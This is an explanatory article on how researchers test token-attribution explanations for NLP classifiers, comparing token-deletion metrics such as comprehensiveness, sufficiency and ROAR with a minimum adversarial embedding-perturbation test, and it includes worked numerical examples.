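# Adversarial embedding perturbations as an alternative to token removal in evaluating NLP explanations

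## Token-importance explanations and what it means to test them

A token-importance explanation scores each token of a language model's input by how much it contributed to one prediction. (A token is the unit in which a model processes text, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.) Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) call a procedure that produces these scores an attribution method. The many attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell which scores to believe. The usual check is to delete the tokens with the highest scores and see how much the prediction changes. An alternative from 2020 keeps every token in place and measures the smallest adversarial change to the top tokens' numerical representations that flips the prediction.

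Researchers still use token scores on current models. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes them as the most common kind of "highlight explanation" and cites recent adaptations to decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. For these models, researchers often explain the log-probability of a generated token, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six of them. Attribution methods also still disagree. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that they can produce very different score distributions on decoder-only models. Classifiers are a simpler starting point, though, and the main experiments on the adversarial test used them.

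### One sentence and four sets of scores

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied four attribution methods to the sentence "A very funny movie." They used BERT, an older language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | A | very | funny | movie | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
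| Vanilla PGD | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.079 |
| PGD times input | −0.004 | 0.009 | 0.054 | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Gradient norm | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For the two "times input" methods, Yin and colleagues printed exponentials of the scores, so the table takes logarithms to recover the scores themselves. Yin and colleagues devised the two PGD methods. Both move the whole sentence in many small steps towards a lower score for the predicted class, then derive each token's importance from how its representation moved. The scales differ from row to row, so only the order within a row is meaningful.

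Both PGD methods rank "funny" first, but one ranks "movie" second and the other ranks "very" second. The tests examine a set of top-ranked tokens, such as "funny" and "movie", called the relevant set S. The scores in each of the two gradient rows are nearly equal, so they hardly allow a ranking.

### Embeddings, gradients and the decision boundary

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called the token embedding. In the smaller of the two classifiers that Yin and colleagues tested, each embedding holds 100 numbers. A sentence of n tokens becomes a grid of n rows with d numbers each, and the model does arithmetic on this grid to produce a score for each class. A classifier usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one and predicts the class with the highest probability. "Class score" below means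 the probability of the predicted class.

The gradient gives, for each number in the grid, how fast the class score would change if that number alone went up by a tiny amount. Each token therefore has its own slice of the gradient. The gradient describes the model's behaviour at the input and very close to it, but the rates may be quite different further away.

Every possible grid of numbers can be treated as a point in a large space. The model predicts "positive" in one region of that space and "negative" in another, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. With two classes, each has a probability of one half on this boundary. Real sentences occupy only scattered points because the vocabulary is finite. A continuum of vectors that correspond to no word lies between the embeddings of "funny" and "dull", and the model will still return a prediction for any of them.

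### The standard attribution methods

Seven methods recur in the published comparisons.

- Gradient norm uses the length of a token's slice of the gradient as its score, which is therefore never negative.
- Gradient times input takes the dot product of that slice with the token's embedding. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero.
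- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (for text, typically all-zero embeddings) to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance between the two.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens, so that the contributions add up to the total difference in output.
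- Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, replaces one token at a time with a reference value and takes the drop in the class score as that token's importance.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, drops random subsets of words, records the model's output each time and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose weights serve as the scores.
- SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values, a notion from cooperative game theory: a token's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the tokens could enter the input.

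Researchers often classify occlusion and LIME as "perturbation-based methods" because these methods compute their scores by altering the input. The perturbation test, by contrast, evaluates scores, whichever method produced them.

A toy network from Shrikumar and colleagues shows why the methods disagree. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so gradient norm and gradient times input give both inputs a score of zero. Occlusion does the same, because the output stays at its maximum when either input is removed alone. Shapley values give each input one half, because the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and the scores are averaged over both orders. This effect is called saturation, and a sentiment classifier could saturate in much the same way on a review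 that contains both "hilarious" and "brilliant." Yin and colleagues suspect that saturation explains the flat gradient rows for "A very funny movie."

Integrated gradients handles saturation because the line from the baseline to the input passes through the region where the output is still rising. However, its results can differ from those of the Shapley calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input with value 1, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective", even though the function is simple and fully known.

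### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most readers would choose "funny" and "very" over "funny" and "movie", since "very funny" is praise and "movie" is neutral. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. If the fine-tuned BERT had picked up some quirk involving the word "movie", the less plausible pair, "funny" and "movie", would be the more faithful one.

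Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction nevertheless gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation probably describes the classifier correctly, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed this fault in the data.

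The opposite failure, a persuasive explanation that misdescribes the model, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People using it make better decisions because they learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, but every highlight misdescribes the model. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match what the model did. They advise keeping human ratings, and human labels of the right answer, out of any test of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

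They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Why every test rests on an assumption

An evaluator therefore has no correct answers to check an explanation against. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model, or artefacts of altering the data. If deleting the top tokens hardly changes a prediction, the method may have picked the wrong tokens, or the model may respond strangely to a sentence with missing tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues instead stated axioms that any good method should satisfy and derived integrated gradients from them. But axioms need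 justification too, and the example of the smaller of two inputs shows how much room they leave for taste.

The position in 2026 is similar. Sun writes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that the results can vary with the task and the model. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work either defines faithfulness informally or equates it with the result of particular tests.

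There are partial exceptions. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", a parser has to decide whether "with" belongs to "saw" or to "cat". Replacing "telescope" with "tail" changes the answer. Yin and colleagues treat such nouns as a proxy for the words that truly matter, reasoning that the parser must rely on them. This is a reasonable assumption, although a parser could also guess from how often "saw" and "with" occur together. An ordinary film review doesn't offer even this kind of proxy.

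Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of token scores mostly depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and the claim of independence is false for a phrase like "not funny". The assumption still lets evaluators treat a list of scores as a claim about which tokens matter, which they can check by altering those tokens.

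### Two ways of interfering with a token

Yin and colleagues distinguish between testing what would happen if some important tokens did not exist and testing what would happen if someone changed them adversarially.

The deletion test removes the tokens in the relevant set. If that set contains only "funny" from "A very funny movie.", the model receives "A very movie." or the same words with a blank in its place. The assumption is that the probability of the original class should fall a long way if "funny" mattered. The perturbation test keeps all the tokens and shifts only the embedding of "funny". Here the assumption is that a short shift should be enough to change the predicted class if "funny" mattered, while an unimportant token would need a longer one.

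An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the model's prediction. Random noise of the same size would usually have much less effect. A typical attack uses the gradient to find the direction in which the class score drops fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats the process to try to cross the decision boundary. Attacks on images alter pixel values. Because words are discrete, the corresponding attack on text can alter the embeddings instead, generally producing a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The perturbation test measures the worst case, because an attack searches for the most damaging small change to a token, while deletion tries only one particular change.

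Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues introduced this way of evaluating explanations in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, a preprint of June 2020. They argued that deletion biases the result because the evaluator has to choose something to replace whatever is removed. If black stands for "removed" in a photograph, bright pixels look important and a dark-coloured dog may drop out of the explanation altogether. Their alternative relies on two assumptions about adversarial changes. Changes to the other features should have a weaker influence on the prediction when the important features stay fixed, and small changes to the important features alone should easily alter it.

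Most of their experiments used images, either handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from ImageNet. They also used one text dataset, Yahoo! Answers, with a classifier that sorted sentences into ten topics with 71% accuracy. In the basic version, an attack succeeds as soon as the model predicts any other class. They also described a targeted version, in which the attack has to reach one chosen class, to investigate questions such as why the model labelled a digit as a 7 and not as a 9.

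Yin and colleagues, including Cho-Jui Hsieh, a co-author of the 2020 preprint, gave the test a fuller treatment for language at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They applied it to BERT and a smaller recurrent network on film reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles, and then to a grammar-analysing program like the one in the telescope example. They call the perturbation test "sensitivity", while Hsieh and colleagues call the same quantity "Robustness-S". Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for an unrelated axiom, which requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever changing that feature alone changes the prediction.

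## Testing by deleting tokens

A deletion test needs only a ranked list of tokens and a model that returns probabilities. The evaluator ranks the tokens by importance score, chooses what share of them to remove, and either replaces those tokens with a reference value or deletes them outright. The evaluator then runs the model on the altered sentence and records the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Averaging the results over several shares gives one score for the explanation, and averaging over many inputs gives one score for the attribution method.

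DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that have become standard. Write m(x)_j for the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j on input x, and S for the relevant set. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without S)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(S alone)_j

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should weaken the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those tokens should support the prediction by themselves. Both scores can be negative, since removing tokens sometimes increases the model's confidence.

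The evaluator chooses the size of S. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average length of the evidence that people had marked in each dataset, which works only where such markings exist. Their second version removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and averages the five results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comparison, they also report scores for random rankings, which on film reviews averaged 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency.

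### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives "A very funny movie." a probability of 0.96 of being positive. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Relevant set | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| funny, movie | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| funny, very | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
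| funny, movie, very | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The two PGD methods of Yin and colleagues both ranked "funny" first but differed on second place. Deleting the top one, two and three of the five tokens (20, 40 and 60%) gives an average comprehensiveness of (0.26 + 0.34 + 0.42) / 3 = 0.34 for the ranking with "movie" second and (0.26 + 0.41 + 0.42) / 3 = 0.36 for the ranking with "very" second. The ranking with "very" second also has slightly better sufficiency, 0.02 against 0.03, so it does better on the deletion test.

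The standard shares would not have shown this difference. With five tokens, 1, 5, 10 and 20% all come to one token after rounding up, and 50% comes to three. The test would never remove exactly two tokens, so both rankings would score 0.29.

### Sentences with gaps are unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ordinary reviews has seen few sentences like "A very movie." Such inputs are out of distribution (unlike the training data), so the model's output on them may be weak evidence of how it handles normal text.

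Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They did this for questions about a paragraph, questions about an image, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other. On average, only 1.5 to 2.3 words were left. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

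By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, better than the perfect score of zero. But when people answered questions about paragraphs, they scored 32 on a measure of accuracy with the shortened questions and 81 with the full ones. They also showed hardly any preference between these fragments and fragments made by removing words at random. Feng and colleagues attribute the high probability to the model's overconfidence on inputs where its confidence should be low. In a deletion test, a fragment can therefore keep the probability high even if the original prediction wasn't based on it.

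They tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it to give uncertain answers on such fragments. Its accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. When the task was answering questions about a paragraph, the average question fragment grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Fragments in the other two tasks grew much less, from 1.50 to 2.20 words and from 2.30 to 2.87.

The usual objection to unfamiliar inputs is that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because information disappeared or because the input looked odd. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't find this convincing. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the prediction to change, and that a model whose training included such inputs would be a different model.

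Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on things like the random numbers that initialised the network. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If an evaluator replaces the word with BERT's mask token (a special symbol for a hidden word), every importance score depends on the model's prediction for that symbol alone, which the model could not have learned from the training data.

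This argument is stronger than the usual one, and it supports training the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar. Other proposals leave the model unchanged and try to make the altered inputs more like real ones.

### Retraining without the important features

The most thorough fix is to train a new model on the altered data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, calling their method ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the pixels with the highest importance scores in every training and test image with an average colour, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. Removing the pixels chosen by a good attribution method should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels does.

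Their control experiment is the best evidence that inputs unlike the training data distort deletion tests. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal photographs to 0.5% when they blanked a random 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. The blanked photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network's accuracy fell mostly because it had not been trained on such images.

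They also built an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they removed the 12 useless features first, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the useful features.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets to compare 18 sets of importance estimates, and repeated each training run five times. They also concede that the scores were meant to explain the original network's predictions, not the retrained network's. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it doesn't drop, the features may have been useless, or other features may have carried the same information.

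Retraining has side effects too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of importance maps.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted ROAR to text and dealt with the problem of duplicate information. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model could rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation would then highlight only that word. But once "great" is removed, a retrained model can learn to use "liked", so accuracy stays high and the faithful explanation looks unfaithful.

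Their version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates importance scores after each round of masking and retraining, so "liked" should rank highest in the next round. On one set of long medical records, the gradient method passed the test only with this change. Masking in steps of 10% can still leave some duplicates in place, but masking one token at a time would require a training run for every token.

Across eight datasets and two kinds of network, Madsen and colleagues found that the most faithful attribution method depended on both the model and the task. They also note that retraining would be difficult with large language models, and that their evaluation is impractical for slow attribution methods like SHAP because it needs scores for every example in the dataset.

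Recursive ROAR moves further from the original model than ROAR does, because its later scores explain retrained models. Both are better suited to judging an attribution method over a whole dataset than to checking the explanation of one prediction.

### Making gaps familiar during training

It takes less compute to train the model on sentences with gaps from the start, and then use that same model for both the task and the test. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. They doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every input that kept only a random 5 to 50% of its tokens, with the label unchanged. Accuracy on full inputs fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but the models became much more robust to missing tokens, with accuracy on inputs with gaps up to 22.9 points higher.

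The deletion scores also changed a lot. Hase and colleagues ran a search that tries random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. The best comprehensiveness it found fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, when they switched from ordinary models to counterfactually trained ones. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs push ordinary models to extreme confidence more easily, which inflates the scores.

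The ranking of attribution methods can also change with how the model was trained. On sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, Anchors, which looks for a few words that keep the prediction stable, had better sufficiency than LIME on ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better). On the counterfactually trained models, LIME did better, with 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines this idea with the recursive procedure. The developer fine-tunes a model with masked inputs. The evaluator then masks the tokens with the highest attribution scores, recalculates the scores, and repeats until every token is masked, checking at each step that the masked input is still in-distribution for the model. An attribution method passes if masking the tokens it ranks highest lowers performance more than masking random tokens. The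 model does not need to be retrained between steps.

These repairs still test the original model if the developer adopted this kind of training before releasing it. Otherwise, someone who wants to explain an existing model would have to fine-tune it first, and would then be explaining the fine-tuned version. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that counterfactual training is not guaranteed to remove all influence from random initialisation.

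*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) avoids gaps by using only natural text. It gives a multilingual model a sentence and its translation, matches up the words and checks whether their importance scores agree. However, scores can agree without being faithful. A method that always gave high scores to nouns would be consistent across languages whatever the model was doing. The results also differ sharply from those of deletion. LIME did particularly well in the ERASER comparison, but its scores for matching words had a correlation of only 0.04 in this test.

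### The reference value affects the result

Even with a suitably trained model, the evaluator must choose a reference value to stand in for a missing token. If a feature already equals its reference value, replacing it leaves the input unchanged, so the measured change in the model's output is zero however much the model relies on that feature. Hsieh and colleagues prove a formal version of this, which explains their example of the dark-coloured dog.

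Token embeddings rarely match the reference value exactly, but the same bias can still occur to varying degrees. The farther a token's embedding lies from the reference value, the more deletion changes it. The deletion test therefore mixes a token's importance with its distance from an arbitrary reference value.

This can also favour some attribution methods over others. For example, replacing tokens with zeros tests much the same change that integrated gradients measures from its all-zero baseline. Hsieh and colleagues found that methods with a zero baseline did better when the test also used values near zero. A good result in such a test may therefore reflect the use of similar values in both the method and the test.

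Hase and colleagues compared five options for text:

- hiding the token from the model's attention mechanism, which is the part that lets each token draw on the others
- replacing it with the mask token
- cutting it out of the sentence
- setting its embedding to zero
- filling the gap with likely words from a language model and averaging the predictions.

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa (a close relative) on each of two datasets, removed the same random tokens in all five ways, and compared how much accuracy fell. Because the removed tokens were the same, any difference had to come from how they were removed. Hiding tokens from attention and using the mask token reduced accuracy the least. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and cutting tokens out was up to 4.7 points worse than hiding them for RoBERTa.

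Filling the gaps with likely words produces the most natural sentences, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. This may be because a likely word can add a meaning of its own. The gap in "A very ___ movie." could be filled with "good" or "bad", and neither is neutral. Hsieh and colleagues point out more generally that a test using generated replacements inherits the biases of the model that generates them.

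After counterfactual training, the differences between the replacements almost disappeared, though Hase and colleagues left out the filling method here because it required too much computation. For ordinary models, they recommend hiding tokens from attention or using the mask token. But GPT-2, an early text-generating model, has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) used its end-of-text marker instead in *Normalized AOPC*. That marker has a meaning for the model, so it is a questionable substitute for a missing token.

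### All removed tokens count alike

The deletion test uses importance scores only to rank tokens. In the vanilla PGD row for "A very funny movie.", "funny" has a score of 0.399 and "movie" has 0.199. Another method might give them 0.30 and 0.29. If both methods rank the tokens in the same order, they get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though the first scores "funny" twice as high as "movie" and the second scores them almost equally.

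Even the order of tokens within a single share is irrelevant, because removing "funny" and "movie" produces the same sentence whichever ranks first. Averaging over several shares recovers some of the order, but only where the shares separate the tokens, as the five-token example showed.

Some tests use the sizes of the scores. One removes tokens one at a time and calculates the correlation between their scores and the resulting probabilities, which requires running the model once for every token. Another, soft erasure, blanks more of a token's embedding the higher the token's score is.

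### Raw scores are hard to compare across models

Is a comprehensiveness of 0.25 good? Edin and colleagues show that it depends on the model, even when the explanation is perfect. Their first example uses two simple models that add up four inputs, each equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both return 1.0, and the true importance of each input is simply its weight. Removing the inputs of f₁ in order of importance lowers the output by 0.4, then by 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total, an average of 0.75. The same procedure for f₂ gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second score is better only because f₂ concentrates on one input. (Edin and colleagues average over every step of the removal, not just over five shares.)

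Interactions between inputs also affect the score. In a third model, each of two pairs of inputs contributes as long as at least one member is present. Removing only one member of a pair changes nothing, so the highest comprehensiveness any ranking can reach is 0.6. In a fourth model, a pair contributes only when both members are present, so removing either one removes the pair's whole contribution, and the highest possible score is 0.925. A review that contains both "hilarious" and "brilliant" may behave like the third model, while "not funny" may behave more like the fourth.

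The same thing happens with real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, some to argue that a new training method makes models easier to explain.

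Their remedy is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every order of the tokens, and a ten-token sentence has over 3.6 million. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. With five candidates, an input of 100 tokens took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. For models trained on news articles, the limits didn't stabilize until the search kept 1,000 candidates. The researchers suspect that these models depend on combinations of words, but they haven't confirmed it.

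Rescaling often changed which models looked most faithful. It changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model much less, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between raw and rescaled results. An evaluator who only wants to choose an attribution method for one model can therefore probably skip rescaling. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because its limits come from the same kind of deletion as the scores.

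### The case for deletion

Despite these problems, deletion has practical advantages. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each need about five extra runs of the model per explanation. They need no gradients, so an evaluator can apply them to a model available only through an online service, as long as the service returns probabilities. The change is also easy to understand, since anyone can read the sentence without the word "funny".

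There is also some evidence that deletion scores detect real differences. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began from the fact that faithfulness metrics contradict each other. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked LIME's explanation as the best of four and sufficiency ranked it as the worst. To decide between metrics, they introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

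D(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Because nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, Chan and colleagues paired the output of an attribution method, u, with random scores, v, for the same input and assumed that u is almost always more faithful. They show that if this assumption fails with a small probability ε, the estimate is off by no more than about ε. They tested six metrics on 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

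| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation of scores with probabilities as tokens return) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with probabilities after removal | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the prediction flips | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
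| Whether removing the top token flips the prediction | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

The last metric does so badly because a tie counts as a failure. Removing one token rarely flips a prediction, so the real and the random explanation usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they ranked highest and require little computation.

I would not read too much into the figures, though. A coin toss would score about 50%, and even comprehensiveness ranks random scores at least as high as a real method's scores in roughly a quarter of cases. Diagnosticity can't show whether the metric or the attribution method is at fault. Beating random scores is also easier than choosing between two serious methods. Two of the four kinds of attribution method behind the real explanations, LIME and word omission, compute their scores by removing words, which probably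 gives deletion metrics an advantage.

The results also vary with the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticity of 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency, both below chance. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences and uses edited models to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Using edited models reduces the dependence on random scores, but the method applies to a different kind of explanation.

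Chan and colleagues cite the perturbation test as related work but do not include it among their six metrics. Their study supports comprehensiveness and sufficiency over other metrics that delete tokens, but it does not show how either compares with a test that deletes none.

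## Testing by the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction

A deletion test removes the relevant tokens and measures how far the probability falls. The perturbation test instead measures the smallest perturbation of those tokens' embeddings that changes the predicted class.

### The minimum perturbation norm

For a sentence x and a relevant set S, the test measures

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖, subject to f(e(x) + δ) ≠ y and δ = 0 outside S

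- e(x) is the grid of token embeddings, with n rows of d numbers.
- f returns the class that the model predicts for any such grid, and y is the class it predicts for the unaltered sentence.
- δ is a second grid of the same shape, which holds the amount to add to each number.
- ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of all its squared numbers.
- The condition "δ = 0 outside S" leaves every other token exactly as it was.

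If a classifier uses 100 numbers per embedding, the five tokens of "A very funny movie.", counting the period, have 500 numbers in total. If S contains only "funny", the attack may change only that token's 100 numbers. Adding 0.3 to one of them and 0.4 to another makes a change of length 0.5. ε(S) is the length of the shortest change to the embedding of "funny" that turns the prediction negative.

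This test counts a perturbation only if it changes the predicted class. With two classes, lowering the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 would not count, whereas comprehensiveness for the same drop would be 0.48. Deletion tests can also use this criterion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* removes tokens in steps of 5% and records how often the prediction flips.

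### Perturbing the relevant set or everything else

Hsieh and colleagues turn each of their two assumptions into a measure. If small changes to the important features alter the prediction, a good relevant set should have a low ε(S). It should also have a high ε(S̄), where S̄ is all the tokens outside S, because an attack that can't change the important tokens has to make a larger change to the others.

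The two measures resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A low ε(S) suggests that the prediction depends on the relevant set, and a high ε(S̄) suggests that the relevant set is enough to maintain the prediction.

On text, the second measure, ε(S̄), hardly separated good rankings from bad ones. On the Yahoo! Answers questions, Hsieh and colleagues' summary score for ε(S̄) was 1.71 for random rankings and between 1.74 and 2.13 for real attribution methods. For ε(S), random rankings scored 7.64 and real methods between 2.41 and 4.04. The range for ε(S̄) may be narrow because the relevant sets contained at most five keywords, so an attack on the other tokens could usually perturb most of the sentence. Yin and colleagues kept only ε(S) when they adapted the test for language models.

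Hsieh and colleagues' targeted version replaces the condition f(e(x) + δ) ≠ y with f(e(x) + δ) = t for a chosen class t. For an image of a handwritten 7 with 9 as the target, the relevant region was the upper left, where extra white pixels would close the loop of a 9. With 2 as the target, it was the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2. The targeted norm can never be smaller than the ordinary one, because reaching any other class satisfies the ordinary condition. With only two classes, the two versions are identical.

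### Comparing rankings at equal set sizes

Adding a token to S can only lower ε(S) or leave it the same. If S contains "funny" and "movie", an attack can still make any change it could make to "funny" alone, leaving "movie" unchanged. An attribution method that marked every token as relevant would therefore get the lowest possible value. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that ε(S) can't be lower for any subset than the size of the smallest perturbation of the whole input. ε(S) equals this minimum once S contains all the features that this perturbation alters.

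A fair comparison therefore needs relevant sets of equal size. The evaluator takes the top-ranked tokens at several sizes, computes ε(S) for each set, and reports the area under the resulting curve, calculated with the trapezoidal rule. Yin and colleagues use the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens. A smaller area is better.

No ranking of tokens is guaranteed to give the best set at every size. Suppose a prediction flips either when token A moves by 1 or when tokens B and C each move by 0.5. The best single token is A, with a norm of 1. The best pair is B and C, with a norm of √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, but a ranking that starts with A can't have both B and C in its top two. Fel and colleagues note that the best set can change drastically from one size to the next.

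### The linear case

A linear classifier allows an exact calculation. It computes a logit, which is the score before conversion to a probability, as a weighted sum of the embeddings:

logit = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + … + wₙ·eₙ + b

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, wᵢ is a vector of weights for that position, and b is a constant. The prediction is positive when the logit is above zero. Suppose the logit is a positive number m, called the margin. An attack on the tokens in S must lower the logit by m to reach the decision boundary.

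A change δ alters the logit by w_S·δ, where w_S holds the weights of the tokens in S. For a change of given length, this product falls fastest when δ points exactly opposite to w_S, and the fall is then ‖w_S‖ × ‖δ‖. Setting that equal to m gives

ε(S) = m / ‖w_S‖

This change only reaches the boundary, and a tiny extra step crosses it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the same formula for perturbations of a whole input, where it is the distance from a point to a flat surface. With several classes, the method computes this distance for each rival class and takes the shortest. The restriction to a set S and the example below are illustrations, not published results.

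For a given sentence, m does not depend on S, so only ‖w_S‖ affects the comparison between relevant sets. The gradient of the logit for token i is wᵢ. Choosing the tokens with the largest gradient norms therefore gives the lowest ε(S) at every set size.

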